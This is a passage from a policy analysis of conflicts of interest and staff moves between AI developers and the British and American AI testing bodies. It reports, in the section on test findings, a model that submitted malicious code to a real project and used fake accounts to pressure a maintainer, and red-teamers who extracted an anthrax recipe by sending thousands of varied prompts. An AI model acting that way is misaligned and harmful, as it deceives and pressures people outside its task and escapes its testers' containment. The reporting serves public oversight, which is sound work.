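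*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) has a much stronger design but bears less directly on job moves. It compares the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank. At many state-chartered banks, the two take turns on a schedule fixed by law. A bank therefore cannot choose its examiner or wait for a friendlier one, so any consistent difference between the ratings should come from the examiners. The data covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax*.

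Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and that state examiners partly offset these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks whose state examiners were unusually lenient compared with the federal ones were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

The researchers found no support for a revolving-door explanation. They attributed the gap to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. Their test compares one kind of agency with another, so it does not rule out favouritism by individuals. The banks were also too small to have resident teams, as large banks do. Even so, the result suggests that an overseer with too few skilled people may be lenient simply because it cannot do the work properly.

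### What companies get when they hire an ex-regulator

Companies' reasons for hiring former regulators offer another way to tell the theories apart. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015. The number of top executives per firm who had worked at a regulator rose by 24 percent. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its shares rose by 0.6 percent on average compared with others in its industry, and by 0.8 percent if the hire was for the board or a top-three executive position.

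The share prices prove little, because investors would welcome either a skilled manager or someone with friends at the regulator. The firms' later behaviour is more informative. In the following quarter they became less risky on several measures and did more to manage risk, and the change was largest when the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors firms' risks. This looks like hiring for expertise, though some firms may have decided to become more cautious first and then hired an ex-regulator to help. The study begins when the official arrives at the firm, so it cannot show whether they had earned the job with a favour.

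*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, a more recent study that looks beyond finance, finds that companies prefer recruits from the agencies that regulate them most, and appoint more of these recruits when regulation of the companies tightens. After a fairly large increase in restrictiveness (one standard deviation), appointments rose by 10.3 to 28.9 percent of the average. That would make equal sense whether companies wanted help complying with the new rules or softening them.

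Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang traced the full careers of senior federal regulators. Those who moved between government and the private sector issued more enforcement actions than those who did not, and oversaw more rules and more complex ones. The researchers take this as evidence against capture. It supports the human capital theory, but companies may also choose officials who were already energetic or who worked on the busiest subjects. The finding about complexity also fits a less flattering view, that officials profit from rules only they and their former colleagues can follow.

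*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarising its authors' article, argues that the whole debate has gone wrong by treating the revolving door as one practice. The studies so far support this. The term covers a patent examiner joining an applicant, a prosecutor joining a defence firm and a supervisor becoming a bank's head of risk.

### Coming from industry and leaving for it

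Nearly all this research is about people leaving a regulator. The more pressing concern for a new AI oversight body will at first be people joining it from industry, and there is little evidence about them. The most direct study is more than thirty years old and concerns Australian nursing homes. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) examined the attitudes of government inspectors and found three forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the particular problems that homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough about enforcement. An inspector could have one of these attitudes without the others.

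Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. But hoping for a future job in the industry predicted identification with it and sympathy for its problems, while having worked there in the past predicted neither. On this evidence, an inspector who has never worked in the industry but would like to is more of a concern than one who has left it for good.

The study measured what inspectors thought, which may differ from what they did in a nursing home. Inspectors who already liked the industry might also have been more inclined to want a job there, so their sympathy may partly explain their hope of a job, rather than the reverse. Nursing-home inspectors also rarely start the job owning shares in the homes they inspect, so the finding may not apply to former developer staff who still hold equity.

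The result for senior managers suggests that the job a person held matters as well as the company they worked for, which most conflict rules ignore. Someone who ran part of a company has defended its decisions and dealt with the cost of regulation, while an engineer or a compliance lawyer like Segarra may have spent years finding fault with how the company worked.

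## Britain's AI Security Institute: hiring from the labs into government

The British government faced the staffing problem before any other. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that had almost no technical staff when its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, started work in June 2023. Three years later the institute employed about 200 people, including more than 100 technical staff. Several of the most senior of these had come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

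*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Star, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. The companies soon pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models.

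In November 2023 the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated that the institute was "not a regulator", would never declare a system safe, and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The taskforce had also been looking for new uses for AI in public services, but the department gave that work to its own policy staff. The Atomic Energy Commission had tried a similar separation inside one agency. The conflict between promoting a technology and overseeing it is milder in the British case, because the institute does not issue licences.

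The government is also a customer of the companies its institute tests. Around the time it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it signed a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

### Faster hiring and higher pay

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which can take months. Leading AI researchers expect to start a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it.

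In 2024 the institute asked for help, and the Commission tried "class approvals", which let the institute fill a small number of posts of an agreed kind without open competition. In return, the institute had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on how it used these exemptions. The Commission publishes the exemptions it approves for senior posts. It later raised the number of exemptions the institute's department could use and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

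Open competition exists partly to stop officials from hiring their friends, which is a danger in such a small field. The interviews and reports are reasonable substitutes, but they address whether candidates are good enough and whether the process is fair. They would not reveal that someone owns shares in a developer or hopes to return to one. The exemptions are also meant to bring in specialists for a fixed period, so people who join the institute by this faster route tend to have a set leaving date.

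Institute staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, including a "technical talent allowance" on top of the basic salary. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of the basic salary into a pension. In early 2026 its parent department offered at most £174,000 for the director general in charge of all the department's AI work (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). A researcher at the institute can therefore earn more than four-fifths as much as one of the department's top officials.

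That is still a small fraction of what the companies pay. Many recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages, The Star reports, and some described their time in government as a "tour of duty". The idea probably helps recruitment, since it is easier to give up high pay for two years than for a career. But someone on a tour of duty is probably thinking about their next job, and the nursing-home study suggests that this matters more than where they worked before.

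The institute also offers researchers things that are hard to get at a company. They test unreleased models from several developers, whereas an employee of one developer normally sees only that developer's. They have priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and they don't have to ship a product. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Security clearance takes longer, because the usual level requires about two years' residence in Britain and the highest about ten. A recruit from San Francisco may therefore start work long before being allowed to see secret material.

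The institute costs £66 million a year, compared with about $10 million for the American centre. Some of that money goes towards enlarging the pool of experts, and by 2026 its alignment grants had funded more than 60 outside teams. Some of its own staff came from universities and the intelligence agencies rather than the labs. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the red team (the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses), joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

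### The recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance work before she became the institute's chief technology officer in 2023. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He accepted a job as research director in December 2023, started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks well enough to make informed decisions. He also thought he could do more good at the institute, because very few senior researchers did technical work closely tied to policy. He consulted many people before deciding, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

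Irving also had a more personal reason for moving to the institute. Safety work at a developer makes models safer but can also speed up AI progress. He believed the benefits often outweighed this risk, but the trade-off made him uncomfortable, and the move was a relief. He did not mention money or prestige as reasons.

A body that pays far less than industry will tend to attract people who share Irving's worries, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency attracts people who already care about the environment. This gives some protection against capture, but it could also leave the institute with staff who all have similar ideas about which risks matter.

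In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave the institute in 2026, Irving says that when he left DeepMind he assumed the most useful safety research had to happen inside a developer, close to the best models. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks safety teams at the companies pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. His account closely resembles cultural capture, though one person's memory does not prove it, and he seems to have noticed it only after leaving DeepMind. When the institute hired him, he was critical of the industry's pace but still shared its assumptions about where good research gets done.

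The institute's directors have come from outside the labs. Oliver Ilott had been a senior official in the prime minister's office before becoming director. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, the former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and start-up founder who had helped set up the institute, became director. Nate Burnikell, a career official, became chief strategy officer, UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

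This division of labour is deliberate. The Civil Service's 2026 advert for the director's job, *Director AISI*, made the director and a chief research officer equal leaders, with the research officer running the science and the director in charge of policy, national security and operations. An official with no history at a developer therefore has a large say in how the institute deals with the companies, much as non-accountants outnumber accountants on the PCAOB's board. The British arrangement rests on a job description, though, so a future government could give both posts to former developer staff without changing any law.

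Leung's position was more awkward because in August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, dividing her time between the two jobs, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. The second job included helping AI deliver economic growth, and the AI minister later credited her with establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. For about a year, she helped both to promote the technology and to lead the body that tested it. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission had a stronger conflict of interest because they could approve a reactor, but the British government could easily have avoided Leung's by appointing someone else.

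### What Ian Hogarth sold and kept

Hogarth's case is the best documented because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published his terms in a register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He agreed the terms with the department's most senior official when he became chair in June 2023.

The department found that four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, as well as his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that the department did not consider in scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators, but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

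Unusually, Hogarth received the June 2023 price for his shares, whatever they were worth when the sale went through. Shares in a private company can take months to sell, and their owner might be tempted to wait for a higher price, or to go easy on the company in the meantime. With the price fixed, Hogarth could gain nothing from either. Other oversight bodies could copy this fairly easily, since it removes the incentive on the first day without forcing a rushed sale.

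The condition was expensive. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the first valuation would have been worth about $22 million at the second, ignoring the new shares issued in between. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth told the New York Times. He was an established investor with other holdings, but a young engineer with most of their savings in one developer's shares might well have refused the same terms.

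Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, and chaired a company called Phasecraft. At Plural, he agreed to stay out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope and to have no direct financial interest in them, though he could still be a passive minority investor in a fund that held them. In government, he agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses.

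Inside information is the hardest part to control. The chair of a body that tests unreleased models may learn, months before other investors do, what those models can do and which start-ups they might put out of business. Even if Hogarth keeps this from his partners, he will still know it when he considers an investment. No misuse has come to light. A stricter rule would have barred him from technology investing while he was chair, but he might then have turned the job down.

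The published terms still compare well with what the public usually learns about conflicts at a regulator. They list the companies, the pricing method and the decisions he had to avoid. The register omits the size of his stakes and the dates he sold them. Those dates would have shown how long he held Anthropic shares while his team was starting work.

### Staff, secondees and people who leave

Much less is public about the rest of the staff. As civil servants, they have to declare outside interests that could conflict with their work. For up to two years after they leave, they may need permission to join a company they dealt with in government, and their former department can delay the move or attach conditions. These rules apply across the civil service and were not designed for a body whose technical staff have few obvious next employers.

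Secondment is a weak point because a tester who remains on a developer's payroll has a more direct conflict of interest than one who has resigned. Such a tester would at least need to avoid working on that developer's models. The founding paper included plans for companies to lend people to the institute, and several companies and civil society groups had already offered. The institute's careers page still mentions secondments and consulting contracts.

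Journalists at openDemocracy found a different problem in the AI Security Institute's parent department. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent that person straight back to do the same job. Rules for officials who leave government are meant to stop them from lobbying their old colleagues, but this person kept working with those colleagues while employed by the think tank.

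The institute's leaders have mostly not gone to developers:

| Person | Post at the institute | Came from | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Prime minister's office | Senior AI posts elsewhere in government |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ | Back to GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | Part-time vice-chair and a fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
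| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Google DeepMind, earlier OpenAI | Starting a non-profit research group, and still advising the institute |

Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Leung changed roles in September 2026 for personal reasons, and Irving moved back to California for family reasons. Such people are hard to replace, and in October 2026 the institute was still inviting potential research directors to get in touch.

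These few prominent people may not be typical. Press reports rarely cover a researcher who leaves after two years, though the researchers know most about how the tests work. If one of them took those details to a developer, the damage could resemble the KPMG leak. The institute could largely settle how typical these cases are by publishing, without names, how many leavers join companies it tests.

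The best-known people to have moved to developers are the politicians and advisers who created the institute. City AM reports in *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* that Sunak now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and that his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs Anthropic's external affairs. Sunak's permission to take such work came with a two-year ban on lobbying the government, but such a ban does little to limit what a person can tell a new employer.

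Matt Clifford's case tested how much overlap between government and company roles the public will accept. He helped build the original taskforce and later advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency that buys Anthropic's technology. A government department had reviewed the overlap and agreed that he would stand aside from any business where a conflict could arise.

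The arrangement for Matt Clifford to chair ARIA while working for Anthropic lasted five days, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called it a clear conflict of interest, and Clifford announced that he would resign. Nobody accused him of doing anything improper. Hogarth had agreed to give up his stake in Anthropic when he took his own post as chair, whereas Clifford would have drawn a salary from the company while holding a public post. Recusal seems to be a poor remedy for a current tie to a company, though it may be enough for a past one.

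### What the tests have found

The institute's record suggests that people hired from AI companies can be tough on the industry. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. In spring 2026 the red team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. In another test, four of the institute's experts used software to send thousands of varied prompts to a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot eventually gave them a full recipe. The institute reports the flaws it finds to the developer, which tries to fix them.

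The institute also measures what models can do. It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network far faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. It also found that two of the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its study of how chatbots change people's political opinions appeared in the journal Science.

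In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of how they had worked with the institute and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards, as Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it. The institute published its results six days later, and security experts cited them widely.

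A company benefits from being able to tell customers that a government has tested its model. The institute refuses to certify anything, but customers may still take the test for an endorsement. The institute can find and report a hole in a safeguard, but the developer decides whether the repair is good enough and whether to release the model in the meantime. The institute could not properly test the final safeguards for GPT-5.5. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A better measure would be how many of these the companies fixed before release.

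The institute has also had a serious accident. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had behaved in "novel and potentially deceptive" ways during a cybersecurity test, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026). The institute's later account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left the model connected to the internet. The institute found no resulting harm and published its investigation. Skilled staff had misjudged how to contain the model they were testing, which is a reason for someone outside the institute to check its methods too.

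The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, which makes that work harder to judge. Some of this secrecy is plainly necessary, since nobody should publish instructions for making anthrax. But as with the nuclear industry's peer reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished findings are harsher than the published ones, or whether the institute treats some companies more gently than others.

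Its leaders have been willing to give the government bad news in public. On 30 November 2026 the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A body captured by the developers would be unlikely to volunteer this. But several developers' leaders have issued similar warnings, and a general warning harms a company much less than a finding that its latest model is unfit for release.

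### Access that others can withdraw

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. The advert for its director asked for someone who could deal with developers by "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust". These aims can conflict. The New York Fed's examiners worried that pressing Goldman Sachs too hard would make it less forthcoming, even though they had legal authority. The institute has more reason to worry, because a company it offended could stop sending models.

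The AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. The institute may learn some of a company's methods without seeing its training records. Irving and Leung knew how their former employers worked, but that knowledge goes out of date, and nobody at the institute can properly update it without those records.

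In September 2026 the institute lost access through no fault of its own. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

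The White House dropped the request in October, 17 days after it became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a sign that the Trump administration was softening towards international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that Britain can no longer assume it will get early access. They want the institute to do more work that does not depend on such access, such as helping to set standards for British testing firms, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

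Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models before companies sell them in Britain. The institute would then depend less on the companies' goodwill, and its staff would find it easier to report unwelcome findings. This would not fully solve the problem of September 2026, since an American developer under conflicting orders from two governments would probably obey its own. The developer might also release the model in Britain late or not at all.

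## The American AI centre: disputes over who may lead and advise it

Britain's institute recruited senior technical staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind without much public argument. Its American counterpart, a small unit of the Commerce Department, also looked to AI developers for leaders but had much more difficulty. In 2024 some staff reportedly objected to a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2026 the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher within days of his appointment, and the government scientist who replaced him resigned after about three months. The usual worries about insiders, such as shareholdings and future jobs, played little part in these events.

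### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. The leading developers made voluntary commitments to share details of their models with the institute and follow the government's testing guidelines. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no developer or other part of the federal government is legally required to act on the institute's findings.

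President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in 2025. Within weeks, AI safety advocates were protesting at reports that his administration was targeting NIST (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to restrict them.

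On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two people familiar with the centre had told Transformer that summer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden.

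### Paul Christiano and the objections of 2024

Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. He helped develop a now-standard method of training models using people's judgements of their answers. After leaving, he founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. He became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, about three years after he left OpenAI. A cooling-off period of one or two years, like those for bank examiners and FAA officials, would not have kept him out.

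VentureBeat, a technology news site, had reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff opposed Christiano's appointment and had threatened to resign. The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how widespread the opposition was. The staff objected mainly to his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into preventing AI catastrophes. They reportedly feared this would compromise the institute's objectivity.

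Conflict-of-interest rules can make people sell shares or wait before taking a job, but they can't do much about an objection to someone's beliefs. The objection still deserves an answer, since a body whose senior staff all share one view of the risks may overlook others. But many of the people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities learned to do so because they were worried about catastrophe, and an overseer that excluded them would have few qualified people left to hire. It is probably better to appoint people with other views alongside them.

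Christiano stayed on when the administration changed. Transformer reported that by summer 2026 the centre was widely considered to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, and named him as an example.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he was out after four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. The Washington Post, as cited by the trade publication MeriTalk, reported that the White House acted after realising he had worked there. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from a Commerce Department official, who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided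 to go in a different direction. Sources told Mitchell that Burns had still been in the process of joining.

Anthropic was in a public fight with the government at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Despite this, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model.

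Caution about Burns was reasonable, because as director he would have overseen tests of models made by his recent employer and its rivals. Officials with such conflicts usually divest and recuse themselves for a year or two, while a deputy handles decisions about the old employer. None of the published accounts suggests that anyone tried this with Burns, or that his finances were the problem.

Officials seem to have objected to one particular company, not to people from the technology industry in general. Two Silicon Valley figures, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had been key architects of the administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

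The episode may have made it harder to recruit others like Burns. A researcher who leaves a developer for government already gives up most of their pay. They now also risk the White House falling out with their former employer and dismissing them before their hiring is complete.

### The halt to published evaluations

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, noted this in a letter asking the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible (Budd, 2026).

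A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The centre was to continue testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's report, said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. In May the Commerce Department had already removed a description of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, without explanation.

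Officials worried that criminals or hostile states might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help them. That risk justifies withholding parts of a report, but it is a weak reason to withhold all of it, since Britain's institute published its own results on Mythos.

The halt was less complete than some accounts suggest. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged the new Chinese model to be probably the most capable that anyone could download at the time. The assessment put the model's general ability about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The same month, the centre and the British institute published their joint evaluation of another Chinese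 model as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. NIST's website shows that the centre has since published draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and on handling incidents during training and testing.

The model assessments the centre has published since June appear to cover only Chinese models. Americans can therefore read its assessment of a Chinese developer's safeguards, but not what it found wrong with the models most of them use. The assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) reminded Lutnick that the administration, in its own AI Action Plan, had told the centre to research these subjects and publish "as appropriate".

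The Atomic Energy Commission also tried to keep awkward test results quiet, but by then Congress had required it to publish its safeguards committee's advice. Congress has not written the AI centre's duties into law, so the centre has no comparable requirement to publish.

The halt also left companies free to describe the centre's findings themselves. *SCOOP: Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in June, during a dispute with the government, Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well have been true, but the centre was not publishing such reviews at the time, and the public heard its view from the company it had tested.

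### Chris Fall and decisions made elsewhere

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Published accounts of his career mention no job at an AI developer, so he would have raised few of the usual concerns about industry insiders.

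In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon raised safety concerns about the company with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic had to take its Mythos and Fable models offline for two to three weeks. A government would want advice from its own testers on such a decision. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before they went offline. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the outcome. The decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic after the decision. In July the White House also left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of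 software vulnerabilities.

The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July. It gave no reason, but an official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced him out. The department may have needed someone quickly after removing Burns and asked Fall to fill the gap, but the available evidence is inconclusive. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director of the centre while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

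Fall's distance from the AI industry did not make the centre independent of politicians, and he had little say in the biggest decision of his three months. Companies could still try to influence that decision, because their executives could talk directly to the president's advisers. Stigler described this political route, but the June decision fits his theory only loosely. It hurt one of the industry's largest companies, so it looks more like a contest between companies with different allies in government than an industry getting its way.

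Safeguards against political control therefore need to differ from those that deal with insiders. Recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods restrict employees, so they would not have stopped the White House from dismissing a director or blocking a report. A fixed term of office, a requirement to show cause for dismissal and a legal duty to publish would address those problems more directly. Congress is considering bills that would give the centre a basis in law.

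### The comparison with Britain

The centre receives $10 million a year. In 2026 it had about $15 million because it could also spend half of a two-year $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News (2026), puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan.

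| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with the loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Probably fewer than 70 | About 200 |
| Director in early November 2026 | Acting, while also running NIST | Permanent, since August |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Public assessments of new American models | Paused in June 2026 | Continuing |

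The staff figure for the American centre is an estimate based on Transformer's statement that Britain's counterpart has more than three times as many staff. The centre's budget is so small that it limits hiring before any conflict-of-interest rule does. If each employee cost $200,000 in pay and overheads, which would be modest for people with these skills, 60 employees would cost $12 million. That is more than the centre's regular budget, even before any spending on computing.

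Developers' safety documents suggest that the British institute gets more done than the American centre. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the centre. This is weak evidence, because the centre may have found flaws that the companies could not disclose for security reasons, or may have focused on other kinds of test. Transformer rates the American staff highly and blames the centre's weakness on a lack of money, authority and influence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the United States should be able to do what the British institute does, especially since the leading developers are American.

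### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's commercial company and owns a significant stake in it. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He kept his government job, where he was by then a senior technical adviser. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

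The second part of the recusal extends well beyond OpenAI, with good reason. An adviser who helped test an unreleased model from Anthropic or Google would learn a competitor's secrets while serving on OpenAI's board. Even a test of a Chinese model can involve OpenAI. The centre's July assessment of GLM-5.2 compared it with GPT-5.2, and the result could matter to the company. A recusal covering only OpenAI's models would have left Christiano with conflicts in much of the remaining work.

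But the centre's main job is evaluating models, which was also a large part of his work. The Foundation's announcement says that in government he evaluated frontier models, including their abilities that matter for national security, and looked for ways to reduce the risks. Under the recusal, the government can no longer ask him to interpret an ambiguous test result or check a colleague's conclusions about Anthropic's latest model. He can presumably still advise on general research and help to recruit people. He might also help to write testing standards, but OpenAI would be one of the companies using them, and the announcement does not define which matters count as related to OpenAI.

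He therefore kept his title and still gave the government some advice, but it lost his help with the work where his skills were scarcest. This happened two months after Fall left, when the centre had no permanent director. Losing one of its best-known experts is likely to matter in a unit of perhaps 60 people, although other staff can run evaluations and nobody outside the centre can say how much its tests have suffered.

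The government also can't easily benefit from what he learns about how OpenAI manages its risks, because he would break his recusal by using that knowledge at the centre. He also brings to OpenAI's board what he already knows about how the government tests models. There is no sign of misuse like the KPMG leak, but a recusal only restricts what an official works on afterwards, and he still knows about the tests he helped to run.

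Christiano gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers could do a lot to improve matters by themselves. He added that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

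Geoffrey Irving had left Google DeepMind for the British institute because he thought he could do more good in government. Christiano, who had similar worries, joined OpenAI's board at a time when the American government was making little use of its testers. He did not mention the centre's troubles, so any link between them and his move is speculation. If Christiano makes OpenAI's safety committee more demanding, the public may gain more than the centre lost, but outsiders would find this hard to check because much of a board's work is confidential.

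Matt Clifford's attempt that same month to combine a British public post with a job at Anthropic lasted five days. Christiano's recusal was much broader, and he joined a non-profit board rather than running a company's relations with governments. Both cases still suggest that an official with a current tie to a developer must choose between a narrow recusal that is hard to believe and a credible one that can remove most of the job.

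### Reporting to the White House

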